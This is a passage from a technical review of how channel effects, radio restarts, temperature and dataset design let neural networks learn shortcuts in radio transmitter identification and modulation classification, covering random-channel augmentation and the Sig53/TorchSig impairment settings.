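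Adding more days of training data did not help by itself. When both the offset and the channel varied, accuracy was about 5% even with 20 simulated days. In that data, each device had a different set of 20 distortions, so a network could learn to tell the devices apart by their distortions without learning anything about the hardware.

One of their tests comes closer to the shared fixed channel in RadioML 2016. They trained the network on the clean recordings and added offsets only to the test packets, so the network could not have learned to use the simulated offsets as labels. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 4.6% when the offsets were 20 parts per million in either direction, and to 13.6% when they were spread evenly over that range. At 2.4 GHz, an offset of 20 parts per million rotates the signal by about three quarters of a turn over the 16 microseconds of the preamble, and training had never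 required the network to handle such a rotation. The comparison with RadioML is not exact, because the clean recordings may already have contained small offsets.

In these simulations, each device's channel stayed exactly the same, whereas a real channel usually drifts during a day. The channel was therefore a more reliable clue to the device's identity than it would be in most real conditions. The results show that a network will use such a clue when it is available, but not how often real datasets contain one as reliable.

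### Whether the radios themselves changed

The channel alone does not easily explain the cable experiment. All 20 radios used the same cable and attenuator, so the cable could not have identified them, and it should have behaved much the same on both days. Accuracy still fell by 58 percentage points overnight, compared with 75 points for the shared antenna. Something other than echoes therefore seems to have caused a large part of the loss. The difference between the two figures does not measure the effect of echoes precisely, because accuracy with the shared antenna had fallen almost to the level of guessing and could hardly fall further.

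In *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023) propose that the cause is switching the radios off and on. They note that Al-Shawabka and colleagues did not say whether they had switched the radios off between recordings. To test this without echoes, they connected six X310 transmitters by cable to one X310 receiver and made two sets of recordings.

One set contains five-minute recordings of every transmitter from each of 13 rounds, spread over three days, with both the transmitter and the receiver restarted after every recording. A network trained on some of the rounds and tested on another had an average accuracy of roughly 30% to 60%, compared with 17% for guessing. Training on more rounds did not improve accuracy. The other set contains an uninterrupted three-day recording of each transmitter, cut into ten pieces. A network trained on some pieces and tested on another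 misclassified only about 1% of the samples, even though the pieces could be days apart.

Time alone therefore did little harm when nothing was restarted. AlHazbi and colleagues suspect that restarting a software radio changes some of its internal settings. Whenever they restarted one radio, they also restarted the other, so their experiment can't show whether the transmitter or the receiver was responsible.

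However, the uninterrupted recordings do not prove that the network had learned each transmitter's permanent flaws, because there was only one recording of each transmitter. If a restart leaves either radio in a slightly different state, that state stays constant throughout the recording and differs from the states in the other five recordings. The network could then identify the recording instead of the transmitter. A class-specific fixed channel creates the same problem, but here the clue comes from the equipment.

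The two sets differed in cabling as well as restarts. The researchers presumably had to disconnect the cable between short recordings to move on to the next transmitter, but could leave it in place for three days during the long ones. Restarting a recording with the radios left on, and reconnecting the cable in a separate test, would show how much each step matters.

The transmitters were still distinguishable after a restart, but the network trained on raw samples had not learned to tell them apart reliably. When AlHazbi and colleagues converted the samples into images showing how often each IQ value occurred, accuracy over the cable rose above 90% with five rounds of training data.

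A radio can also change with temperature. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy*, recorded 12 Bluetooth devices for 20 minutes after switching them on. The devices warmed from about 30 °C to 56 °C in the first five minutes and then stayed near 56 °C. A network trained on the first three minutes, when the devices were between 30 °C and 52 °C, was only about 40% accurate on later recordings from the same place, when the devices were just a few degrees above that range. At one of the other locations, its accuracy was about 20%.

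Most of this loss seems to come from the carrier frequency offset, which changed with temperature in a similar way at every location. Removing the offset before classification raised accuracy to about 90% at the original location and 60% at the other. Giving the network the device's temperature as an extra input raised these figures to more than 97% and about 92%.

When Albousayri and Hamdaoui kept the temperature constant, moving the Bluetooth devices caused only a slight drop in accuracy. This differs sharply from the results with WiFi, but Bluetooth signals occupy a much narrower band of frequencies, so echoes usually distort them less. The longest link tested was also only 7.5 metres.

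*Towards Robust RF Fingerprint Identification Using Spectral Regrowth and Carrier Frequency Offset* (2024) reports that the carrier frequency offsets of some WiFi devices drifted considerably, mainly because of temperature, while those of others stayed fairly stable. The offset still helped to tell the devices apart, and a classifier that used it alone was 45.05% accurate.

Drifting offsets are less likely to explain the results from Al-Shawabka and colleagues' laboratory. A common clock synchronised the radios' frequencies, which would have removed most of the drift if the receiver used the same clock. A change of state after a restart remains a possible explanation.

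These experiments show that "based on the channel only" is too strong a conclusion for the laboratory recordings. Changes in the radios can ruin accuracy even when the channel stays the same, and Al-Shawabka and colleagues did not control for them. The evidence that channel changes can also ruin accuracy comes mainly from Cekic and colleagues, whose recordings rule out changes in the hardware. They also repeated the test with 19 fully simulated transmitters whose flaws did not change. With random offsets and channels, accuracy on a new simulated day was only 7.6%, even after training on 20 other days.

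Random simulated channels can stop a network from relying on echoes, but they don't address changes in a radio's behaviour after a restart unless the simulation includes those changes too. To help separate these two causes, *Release Note* (Elmaghbub and Hamdaoui, 2024) provides wired and wireless recordings of WiFi devices during their first 30 minutes of operation, along with measurements of each packet's hardware impairments.

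### Recordings that stand in for transmitters

Researchers still consider the channel a central difficulty in transmitter identification. *Silhouette Score Efficient Radio Frequency Fingerprint Feature Extraction* (2026) warns that the boundaries a classifier learns between devices under one channel may be wrong under another, and that changing the receiver can also shift the devices' features.

In *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence*, Botero, Olney and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on five sets of radio recordings, including the set of 16 radios from Sankhe and colleagues. An encoder is a network that converts signals into features for classifiers to use. The researchers note that each file in such datasets records one transmitter under its own channel conditions, so a network can learn to tell the files apart by their channels. They added several terms to the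 training loss to discourage this.

Their validation data could not show whether the terms had worked. They trained on 80% of each file and validated on the remaining 20%, so both parts had the same channel. They also chose the final version of the encoder by how well a simple classifier could use its features on held-out training data. An encoder that recognised channels could have done well on this measure.

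A separate test used recordings of four outdoor base stations from a day that was not in the encoder's training data, and included 5G signals, which were also new to the encoder. A simple classifier using the encoder's features was 87.6% accurate. The same kind of classifier was 67.9% accurate with an untrained encoder, whose weights were random, while guessing would give 25%. Training clearly improved the features, but the high score without it suggests that these base stations were fairly easy to tell apart. If the classifier's own training examples came from the same day as its test examples, the channel could have helped it with either encoder. Training the classifier on one day and testing it on another would remove this possibility.

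## How random channels remove the shortcut

If a dataset's designer draws a new channel for each example, independently of its class, a classifier can no longer use the channel to guess the label. Bayes' rule shows why, and what else the data need before a network has to learn something that works under other channels.

### The best classifier when channels are random

Let $r$ be the received signal, $y$ its label and $c$ its channel. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The average loss is lowest when the network's outputs match the true probability of each class given the received signal:

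$$p(y\mid r)\;\propto\; p(y)\sum_c p(c\mid y)\,p(r\mid y,c)$$

For channels that vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The channel enters the formula through $p(c\mid y)$, which is how often class $y$ has channel $c$, and $p(r\mid y,c)$, which is how likely that class is to produce the received signal $r$ through that channel. In the class-specific arrangement, $p(c\mid y)$ is 1 for one channel and 0 for the others, so a classifier can infer the label by recognising the channel.

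If the designer draws channels independently of the label, $p(c\mid y)$ is simply $p(c)$:

$$p(y\mid r)\;\propto\; p(y)\sum_c p(c)\,p(r\mid y,c)$$

The weights are now the same for every class, so the channel alone gives no evidence about the class. The best classifier averages over all the channels that could have produced the signal.

If all classes share one fixed channel $c_0$, then $p(c\mid y)=p(c)$ also holds, but the sum over channels has only one term, $p(r\mid y,c_0)$. Independence removes the confound, but the dataset also needs many different channels.

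Random rotations are the simplest case. If the rotation is uniform over the full circle, rotating a received signal by another 20 degrees only reorders the terms of the sum, so the total stays the same. The best classifier therefore gives the same answer at every rotation, like the rule based on squared symbols in the BPSK and QPSK example. It may still rotate the symbols back before classifying them, but it has to estimate the angle from each example instead of always assuming 20 degrees.

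Even when the nuisance is randomised, the best classifier can use features that mix it with the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show this in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. One of their examples is a feature equal to the sum of the label, the nuisance and some noise.

In transmitter identification, a measured carrier frequency offset is a mixture of this kind, because it is the difference between the transmitter's frequency and the receiver's. If transmitters and receivers pair up at random, a high offset is weak evidence for a transmitter whose oscillator runs fast. The offset becomes misleading if fast transmitters are later paired with fast receivers, because the two errors cancel. Such features are harmless as long as the nuisance stays independent of the label after training.

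### What the draws have to satisfy

The derivation assumes that every class has the same distribution of channels. Morin, Cardoso and colleagues (2019) use a looser condition in *Transmitter Classification With Supervised Deep Learning*. They argue that a random parameter cannot reveal the transmitter if its range for that transmitter overlaps with its ranges for the others.

Frequency offset can still help identify a radio when the radios' offset ranges only partly overlap. Suppose one radio's offsets are spread evenly from 0 to 20 parts per million and another's from 10 to 30. Half of each radio's packets fall outside the overlap and identify the radio, and a guess is right for half of the rest, so the offset alone allows 75% accuracy. Where the ranges overlap, reweighting can correct this. Puli and colleagues make the label and the nuisance value independent by giving more weight to examples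 whose nuisance value is rare for their label, but no weighting can help with combinations that never occur in the data.

Each example also needs its own random channel. A simulator that picks a random channel for each transmitter and reuses it for all of that transmitter's examples still produces a dataset with one channel per class. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) avoids this in its simulated data by generating new channel coefficients for every WiFi frame. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) applies a new random channel and noise level to each recorded signal in every epoch (one pass through the training data), so the network trains on many distorted versions of the same recording.

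Finally, the random channels have to cover those that the classifier will meet later. Cekic and colleagues tested this with frequency offsets on their clean recordings of 19 WiFi devices. They enlarged the training set fivefold with copies that had random offsets, either at the two extremes of −20 and +20 parts per million (ppm) or spread evenly between them:

| Offsets in training | Tested with no offset | Tested at −20 or +20 ppm | Tested across the whole range |
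|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| −20 or +20 ppm | 3.3% | 99.3% | 13.5% |
| Evenly spread from −20 to +20 ppm | 96.2% | 90.8% | 95.4% |

A network trained only on the two extreme offsets did not generalise to the offsets between them. At zero offset, its accuracy was slightly below the 5.3% expected from guessing. Every device had the same two offsets in training, so offset was independent of device, and the failure comes entirely from poor coverage of the range.

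The two averages of about 13.5% suggest that each network worked only in a narrow band of offsets. If a network scores about 99% within some band and 5% elsewhere, an average of 13.5% implies that the band covers about 9% of the range, or 3.6 ppm. This would be 1.8 ppm on either side of zero for the network trained without offsets, and the last 1.8 ppm at each end for the one trained on the extremes. This rough calculation suggests that a designer would need to train on offsets every few ppm to cover the range.

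Training on evenly spread offsets lowered accuracy at zero offset by about three percentage points, but gave more than 90% accuracy in all three tests. Accuracy was lowest at the most extreme offsets, perhaps because the training data included nearby offsets on only one side of them.

### Matched draws and the criticism of identical seeds

Cekic and colleagues compared independent draws, which they call "random", with matched draws, which they call "orthogonal". In both, each packet from a device received different added offsets or channels, but with matched draws every device received the same list.

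They tested both on their simulated days, with one day of training data in the offset experiment and two in the channel experiment:

| What varied | Copies of each training packet | Independent draws | Matched draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency offset | 5 | 74.2% | 69.6% |
| Frequency offset | 20 | 72.8% | 82.4% |
| Multipath channel | 5 | 39.6% | 41.2% |
| Multipath channel | 20 | 54.1% | 56.2% |

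Without augmentation, accuracy was 9.7% for offsets and 5.7% for channels, so both kinds of draw removed much of the shortcut. Cekic and colleagues also repeated each test while averaging the network's predictions over several altered copies of each test packet. Including those results, matched draws did better in 14 of 18 comparisons. All four exceptions came from training with only five copies, and three of them involved channels.

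Matched draws have an advantage because a finite set of independent draws differs between classes by chance. One device may get more positive offsets than another, and a network can use that difference. Using the same list of draws for every device removes the difference entirely. However, the advantage for channels is small enough to be noise. In similar tests by Cekic and colleagues on simulated transmitters, results with augmentation varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 to 5 points. The advantage of almost 10 points for offsets with 20 copies is more convincing.

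Boegner and colleagues criticised RadioML 2016 because its generator seeds the impairments identically for every modulation scheme. Identical seeds produce matched draws, but in these results matched draws worked at least as well as independent ones when there were enough of them. The more serious fault in RadioML 2016 is probably that its channel hardly changes.

Giving each modulation scheme its own seed, and changing nothing else, could make the dataset worse, because each scheme would then have its own nearly constant channel instead of sharing one with the others. Separate seeds are safe only if the generator also draws many channels for each class. Nobody seems to have tested this on modulation data, and the comparison by Cekic and colleagues concerns transmitters.

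There is some theoretical support for reusing one random set. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, study how many transformations a researcher needs when the correct answer does not change under a whole group of them, such as all rotations. Let $r$ be the number of dimensions of the space of functions that the model can fit, and $r_{\text{inv}}$ the number of dimensions left when only functions that ignore the transformations remain. They prove that a random set $S$ gives the same statistical benefit as the whole group if its size is at least on the order of

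$$|S| \gtrsim \frac{r}{r_{\text{inv}}}$$

For example, functions of an angle that combine a constant with the first four harmonics have $r=9$. Only the constant is the same at every rotation, so $r_{\text{inv}}=1$, and a suitable set would contain roughly nine random rotations. A set larger by a logarithmic factor can serve many tasks.

The proof covers regression and density estimation with simple estimators, not neural network classifiers. It also requires transformations that can be undone, which excludes channels that completely remove some frequencies. Still, it fits the experiments, where the number of different distortions matters more than whether each class gets its own.

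### Random channels on top of recorded ones

A simulator can start from a clean signal, but researchers who work with recordings usually have to add a random channel to the one already in the recording. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) gives the usual formula, which convolves the recorded signal with a simulated channel and then adds simulated noise. This takes much less work than recording under many conditions, but the result depends on both channels, and the original one may still be correlated with the label.

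Random frequency offsets do not fully hide a device's own offset, because the two add together. On a simulated day, Cekic and colleagues gave each device its own offset between −40 and +40 ppm. If the augmentation adds random offsets from the same range, a device that starts at +30 ppm ends up between −10 and +70 ppm, while one that starts at −30 ppm ends up between −70 and +10 ppm. These ranges overlap by only a quarter of their width, although the average overlap between two devices is two thirds. A very high total offset can therefore come only from a device whose own offset is high. This may be one reason why accuracy with augmentation did not rise above 87.1% in their main comparison, although another of their tables gives 91.5% for what seems to be the same setting.

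Phase is different because adding a random rotation drawn uniformly from the full circle completely hides the original rotation. The total rotation is then uniform over the circle, whatever the original was.

Multipath is the hardest of the three to hide. At each frequency $f$, a channel multiplies the signal by a complex number. If device $i$ sends $X_i(f)$ through the original channel $H_i(f)$, and the augmentation adds a random channel $G(f)$, the network receives

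$$\tilde{Y}_i(f) = G(f)\,H_i(f)\,X_i(f)$$

A spectral null is a frequency at which the paths cancel, so that $H_i(f)=0$. For instance, if two equally strong paths arrive 100 nanoseconds apart and are in phase at the signal's centre frequency, they cancel 5 MHz above and below it, well inside WiFi's 20 MHz band. The product is zero there whatever $G$ is. Each random channel may add its own nulls, but these move from copy to copy while the original nulls stay in place. If every device has its own original channel, the fixed nulls can identify the device.

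Cekic and colleagues give this as the reason why augmentation needs recordings from several days. They kept the total number of training packets constant and spread them over different numbers of simulated days. The table gives accuracy on a new day, with 20 altered copies of each training packet and averaging over 100 copies of each test packet in the channel experiment:

| Days of training data | Channel varies | Channel and frequency offset vary |
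|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | – |
| 2 | 71.8% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 79.7% | – |
| 5 | – | 49.4% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 77.8% |
| 20 | – | 90.1% |

Without augmentation, extra days did little, and accuracy was still only about 6% after training on two days with different channels. A network can memorise a few channels per device, but augmentation adds channels that make those few hard to tell apart, and using different days stops any one set of nulls from always appearing with the same device.

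The need for several days of training data was even clearer with the fully simulated transmitters, when both the channel and the offset varied. With augmentation, accuracy was 81.4% with 20 days of data but only 7.6% with one day, barely better than guessing.

Another solution is to record signals with as little channel distortion as possible. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026) uses 1,000 training packets from each device, recorded one metre from the receiver with a clear line of sight, and then adds simulated echoes, movement and noise. A strong direct path makes deep nulls unlikely, so the added channels should dominate. Any other property that stays constant during a device's recording session would remain in the data, including the changes after a restart that AlHazbi and colleagues suspected.

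GENESYS Lab simulated recordings of ten radios to test augmentation both on signals taken directly from the transmitter and on received signals. The lab first trained a network on one simulated day without augmentation. The network was about 99% accurate on that day at high SNR, but only 52% accurate on the second day, even at 20 dB.

They then trained on the clean transmitter signals. For each batch of 128 short slices, the training program applied a channel made of nine random complex numbers, then added noise at a random level. Accuracy on the second day rose to 91% at 20 dB. A network trained on the clean signals without these distortions did no better than guessing on received signals. One clean recording of each radio was enough, probably because no original channel had left nulls in it.

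The procedure also comes close to matched draws. Each batch mixes slices from different radios, and all of them pass through the same random channel. Over training, each radio's slices pass through nearly the same hundreds of thousands of channels.

The researchers applied random filters with 11 coefficients to received signals in WiFi recordings from DARPA. Accuracy rose by 35% for 50 devices, 51% for 250, 32% for 500 and 41% for 5,000. These are probably relative increases, because the researchers describe the rise from 52% to 91% as a 75% improvement. The results are weaker evidence about new channels than the simulated result, because the researchers do not say that the test recordings came from different days, and they attribute the improvement to reduced overfitting, which could raise accuracy even on familiar channels.

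### Why training does not guarantee invariance

A classifier is invariant to a distortion if its output doesn't depend on the distortion's value. Random rotations make the best possible classifier invariant, but training may not produce that classifier. Cekic and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the network averages over the distortion. Such training only makes the network more likely to use the hardware features.

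The guarantee does hold for some very simple networks. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) analyses networks whose layers only multiply by matrices, trained to minimise squared error. It proves that if the training data include every transformation in the group, the best solution is the same as for a network with the invariance built in. All other points where the gradient is zero are saddles, where the loss decreases in some direction, so there are no worse minima where training could get stuck.

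In the nonlinear networks used in practice, the invariance may hold only for inputs similar to the training data. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks trained on rotated images gave stable outputs for new rotated images of the same kind, but not for rotated images from a different dataset. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) describes a similar limit for shifted images, where augmentation mainly helped with images prepared in the same way as the training images.

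*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) trained networks on transformed handwritten digits, then gradually replaced the test images with pictures of clothing. The invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated quickly, even after a slight change in the data, while networks with built-in invariance kept it. *SEIS* (2026) measures invariance inside a network directly and finds that augmentation raised the score at the narrowest layer from 0.09 to 0.18.

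These experiments all use images, but the same could happen with radio signals. A network might ignore echoes in the modulation schemes it trained on but still react to them in a scheme with a different symbol rate or pulse shape. More random channels would not necessarily help, because the training signals themselves would still lack variety.

Tahmasebi and colleagues also prove that only averaging over the whole group of transformations makes a sufficiently flexible model exactly invariant. Their two results are compatible because a model can be as accurate as the data allow even if its output still changes slightly under some transformations.

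### Averaging over altered copies of the test signal

A network that is only partly invariant may classify a signal correctly under most channels and wrongly under a few. Cekic and colleagues reduce the effect of an unlucky channel by altering the test signal as well. They make $M$ copies of it, add a different random distortion $g_m$ to each, and average the class probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(y\mid r)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid g_m\circ r)$$

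The prediction is the device with the highest average. Averaging brings the network closer to the average over channels in the formula for the best classifier. The original signal might lie close to one of the network's decision boundaries, but most of its altered copies probably will not.

The number of copies matters. In the experiment with two days of channels and 20 matched training copies, accuracy changed as follows:

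| Test signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original packet only | 56.2% |
| 1 altered copy | 54.7% |
| 5 altered copies | 66.5% |
| 20 altered copies | 71.0% |
| 100 altered copies | 71.8% |

A single altered copy gave slightly lower accuracy than the original, because it added another distortion without averaging anything out. Two copies also lowered accuracy when both the channel and the offset varied. Cekic and colleagues explain that averaging over two random factors takes many samples. With 20 days of training data and enough copies, averaging raised accuracy in that experiment from 84.4% to 90.1%.

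Averaging predictions cannot replace training with random distortions. For the network trained on a single day of frequency offsets without augmentation, averaging predictions over 100 copies lowered accuracy from 9.7% to 8.5%. All the copies had offsets unfamiliar to the network, so the average only combined bad predictions.

Averaging over transformed copies of an input gives exact invariance when the set of transformations is complete, but may not when their range is limited. The four quarter turns of an image form a complete set, so turning the image first only changes the order of the copies. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of averaging over rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction, where two differently rotated versions of an image produce different sets of copies, so their averages can differ. The same is true of frequency offsets, since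 adding offsets of up to ±40 ppm to a packet at +30 ppm covers a different range from adding them to a packet at −30 ppm.

### Randomising a real room

Researchers can also vary the real channel while they record. Morin and colleagues did this with 21 software radios fixed to the ceiling of a shielded room of about 180 square metres. Every millisecond, a scheduler chose one radio at random to transmit. This prevented any one state of the room from being linked to a single radio. Such a link may have formed in Al-Shawabka and colleagues' data if their radios took long turns.

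The recordings used three setups. In the plain setup, nothing moved and every packet had the same amplitude. In the second, software scaled the packets by a varying factor, as if the radios were moving closer together and farther apart. The third also included a small robot covered in metal sheets, which wandered around the room and created changing reflections.

The 2019 paper shows its comparisons only in graphs, but Morin, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-based Transmitter identification on the physical layer*, give the figures from a longer version of the study. The first three columns of results come from separate recordings of each setup in the unchanged room. For the last column, the researchers put a metal chair in the room and tested each network on new recordings of its own training setup:

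| Training setup | Plain | Varying amplitude | Robot | Own setup, after adding a chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.8% | 61.5% | 54.1% | 73.6% |
| Varying amplitude | 99.9% | 99.2% | 91.9% | 86.7% |
| Robot and varying amplitude | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.4% | 94.9% |

Varying the amplitude helped even with changes it did not imitate. A network trained with varied amplitude but no moving reflections was 91.9% accurate when the robot was in the room, compared with 54.1% for the network trained on the plain setup. Received power was probably one of the easiest clues in the plain recordings, since each radio was at its own fixed distance from the receiver.

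The robot made the network less sensitive to the chair, but the experiment does not show that the network relied only on the radios' hardware. The radios never moved, so each kept its own direct path to the receiver, and the robot could change only some of the reflections. The radios' channel distributions overlapped more than before but still differed. A chair is also a small change compared with moving the radios or using another room.

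The results were worse when Morin and colleagues combined recordings from 21 receivers. Each transmitter then had many different paths, but the receivers added their own flaws, so the network had much more to learn. After the chair was added, accuracy was 68.8% for the network trained with the robot and 60.4% for the one trained on the plain setup, so the extra variety from the robot still helped.

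An accident during this work produced a real example of a fixed impairment. In *Synchronization and Deep Learning*, Morin, Cardoso and colleagues (2023) describe connecting the radios to a common clock because they assumed better synchronisation could do no harm. Networks still did well on data from the recording they had trained on, but poorly on later recordings, even with the same receiver. One receiver kept working normally. Its clock cable turned out to be faulty, so it had never synchronised with the others.

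Without a common clock, the receiver samples each packet at a slightly different point within a symbol, and the network has to learn to ignore the difference. With the common clock, that point stayed the same throughout a recording and changed when the next one began. Using the common clock reduced accuracy on new recordings by 20 to 60 percentage points. To confirm the cause, the researchers slowed the transmitted symbols to get 16 times as many samples per symbol at the usual sample rate. They then kept every sixteenth sample, which let them choose the sampling point. A network trained at one sampling point was less accurate when tested at others.

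The radios in Al-Shawabka and colleagues' laboratory also shared a clock. If the receiver used that clock too, a constant sampling point could have contributed to the loss of accuracy between days, including the loss over the cable.

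## Choosing the distributions: from RadioML to Sig53 and TorchSig

A designer who randomises the distortions in a dataset must choose which ones to include, how often to apply them and how widely to vary them. Any property that stays constant, or differs from class to class, can still support a shortcut. Sig53 is useful for studying these choices because Boegner and colleagues published the probability and range of every distortion they used, and released TorchSig, the open-source software that generates the data.

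### How Sig53 makes an example

Sig53 has 53 modulation schemes in six families:

| Family | Schemes | What carries the data |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-shift keying (FSK) | 16 | Frequency |
| Orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM) | 12 | Many narrow carriers, called subcarriers, side by side |
| Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) | 8 | Amplitude and angle |
| Phase-shift keying (PSK) | 6 | Angle |
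| Pulse-amplitude modulation (PAM) | 6 | Amplitude, with levels from 0 to 1 |
| Amplitude-shift keying (ASK) | 5 | Amplitude, with levels from −1 to +1 |

TorchSig turns random data into symbols and usually smooths the changes between them with a pulse-shaping filter. Each example contains 4,096 IQ samples. Most schemes have two samples per symbol, so an example holds about 2,048 symbols, or two for each point in the 1024-QAM constellation. Boegner and colleagues wanted examples long enough to represent dense constellations but short enough for the channel to stay constant.

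The dataset comes in two versions. The clean version has about a million training examples and leaves out the distortions, so researchers can add their own. The impaired version has 5.3 million training examples, an average of 100,000 per scheme.

Every impaired example contains noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio drawn uniformly from −2 to 30 dB. RadioML goes down to −20 dB, but Boegner and colleagues avoided such low values because a network can learn almost nothing from signals buried in noise.

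All families except OFDM also receive a random pulse shape, which changes how much bandwidth a signal occupies. For PSK, QAM, PAM and ASK, the pulse-shaping filter has a roll-off factor $\alpha$, and the signal's bandwidth is $(1+\alpha)$ times its symbol rate. The clean version always uses $\alpha = 0.35$, while the impaired version draws $\alpha$ uniformly from 0.15 to 0.60. At two samples per symbol, the impaired signals fill between 57.5% and 80% of the sampled band.

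TorchSig applies six further impairments, each with its own probability and a uniform range:

| Impairment | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Phase shift | 90% | Any angle |
| Time shift | 90% | Up to 32 samples earlier or later, with zeros filling the gap |
| IQ imbalance | 90% | Gain error up to 3 dB and angle error up to 1 degree, either way, plus a small constant offset |
| Frequency shift | 70% | Up to 16% of the sampling rate, either way |
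| Rayleigh fading | 50% | 2 to 20 random channel weights |
| Resampling | 50% | Sampling rate multiplied by 0.75 to 1.5 |

To simulate fading, TorchSig draws complex channel weights from a bell curve, with later echoes weaker on average, and keeps the weights constant for the whole example. With 20 weights and two samples per symbol, the echoes can spread over about ten symbols.

Boegner and colleagues set these ranges by expert judgement and do not cite measurements for them. The sampling rate also sets some limits. A signal with the clean version's pulse shape fills 67.5% of the band, which leaves 16.25% free on each side, so a frequency shift of 16% is about the largest that keeps the whole signal inside the band.

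Sig53 leaves out several effects that real signals have. Its fading never changes during an example and includes no strong direct path. It also has no amplifier distortion or phase noise, the random jitter of oscillators.

### Why some examples skip an impairment

If TorchSig draws the six impairments independently, the share of examples that receive all of them is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.128$$

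or 12.8%. An average example receives 4.4 of the six, and only about 400 of the 5.3 million receive none. Boegner and colleagues kept the probabilities below 100% to make the combinations more varied. Six optional impairments give 64 combinations, whereas six compulsory ones would give only one.

Skipping matters most for fading. A random phase shift can be close to zero, so the training data would include nearly unrotated signals even if every example received a shift. But a random channel with several weights almost always distorts the signal, so without skipping, hardly any training example would be free of echoes.

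An experiment on RML22, a corrected version of RadioML 2016, suggests why this could be a problem. In *Characterization of intended and unintended RF emissions*, Sathyanarayanan (2024) trained a network on signals that all had fading, clock errors and noise. It was 84% accurate on undistorted signals, compared with 100% for a network trained on undistorted signals. On signals with noise alone, it was 52% accurate, compared with 62% for a network trained with noise alone. Training on harsh conditions did not fully prepare the network for mild ones. The experiment did not test whether skipping some distortions would have closed the gap.

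Skipping impairments also leaves a few examples in their original orientation. One in ten Sig53 examples has no phase shift, but fading or a frequency shift still rotates most of these. About 1.5% (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3) have none of the three. A rule that depended on the original orientation would fail on nearly all the other examples, so a network should gain little in training by learning it.

### How the definition of SNR can reveal the class

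Boegner and colleagues also guard against a shortcut unrelated to the channel. In a classification dataset, measuring signal strength as $E_b/N_0$, the energy per bit divided by the noise power per hertz, ties a signal's power to its class. Engineers often use this measure, which is useful for comparing how efficiently different schemes send data.

A scheme with $M$ possible symbols carries $\log_2 M$ bits in each, so its energy per symbol is $E_s = E_b \log_2 M$. In decibels,

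$$\frac{E_s}{N_0} = \frac{E_b}{N_0} + 10\log_{10}(\log_2 M)$$

At equal energy per bit, schemes with more bits per symbol are therefore stronger:

| Scheme | Bits per symbol | Energy per symbol compared with BPSK |
|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1 | 0 dB |
| QPSK | 2 | +3.0 dB |
| 16-QAM | 4 | +6.0 dB |
| 256-QAM | 8 | +9.0 dB |
| 1024-QAM | 10 | +10.0 dB |

Suppose a dataset contains only BPSK and 256-QAM signals, all at an $E_b/N_0$ of 10 dB. The BPSK signals have an $E_s/N_0$ of 10 dB and the 256-QAM signals 19 dB. A network can separate them perfectly by signal-to-noise ratio, without learning anything about their constellations.

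Varying the noise level weakens this shortcut but does not remove it. If $E_b/N_0$ runs uniformly from −2 to 30 dB for both schemes, $E_s/N_0$ runs from −2 to 30 dB for BPSK and from 7 to 39 dB for 256-QAM. About 28% of the signals in each class lie outside the other's range. A classifier that identifies those signals by strength alone and guesses the rest would be 64% accurate.

Sig53 draws $E_s/N_0$ from the same range for every scheme, so the energy per symbol gives no information about the class. Scaling every example to the same total power would not achieve this, because a network could still compare the signal with the noise.

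Signal strength can be a genuine clue in practice, since many radios switch to denser constellations when reception is good. The strength of that clue depends on the radios and their surroundings, whereas the 9 dB gap in the example comes only from the dataset designer's choice of units.

### Sampling rate and bandwidth

Equal energy per symbol gives equal power only if all the schemes have the same number of samples per symbol. If a signal has $L$ samples per symbol, its power is $E_s f_s/L$, where $f_s$ is the sampling rate. The noise power over the whole sampled band is $N_0 f_s$, so the ratio of the two is

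$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{E_s}{N_0}\cdot\frac{1}{L}$$

A scheme with eight samples per symbol is therefore 6 dB weaker than one with two, even at the same $E_s/N_0$. It also changes more slowly from sample to sample and, if the two schemes are otherwise similar, occupies a quarter of the bandwidth. A network could use any of these differences to identify the class.

A constant sampling rate, even one shared by every class, can also stop a network from generalising to other rates. In Sathyanarayanan's experiments, a network trained on signals with two samples per symbol did no better than guessing on signals with eight, and the reverse was also true. Sathyanarayanan attributes this to the network learning to rely on a new symbol starting after a particular number of samples. The networks came to depend on the sampling rate even though it was independent of the label, like a shared fixed channel.

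In Sig53, the problem arises with plain FSK and with minimum-shift keying (MSK), a variant that spaces its frequencies more closely. Both spread weak energy far outside their main band, so the clean version gives them eight samples per symbol, while most other schemes have two. Unless this difference is corrected, a network trained on the clean version can easily use it to pick out the eight FSK and MSK schemes.

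For the impaired version, Boegner and colleagues apply a random low-pass filter to these signals and lower their sampling rate, which leaves between 1.25 and 3.75 samples per symbol. They compare this to a receiver that detects a signal in a wide band and extracts the part of the band around it. The other FSK schemes already smooth their frequency changes with a Gaussian filter, so these schemes keep two samples per symbol and their filter width is randomised instead.

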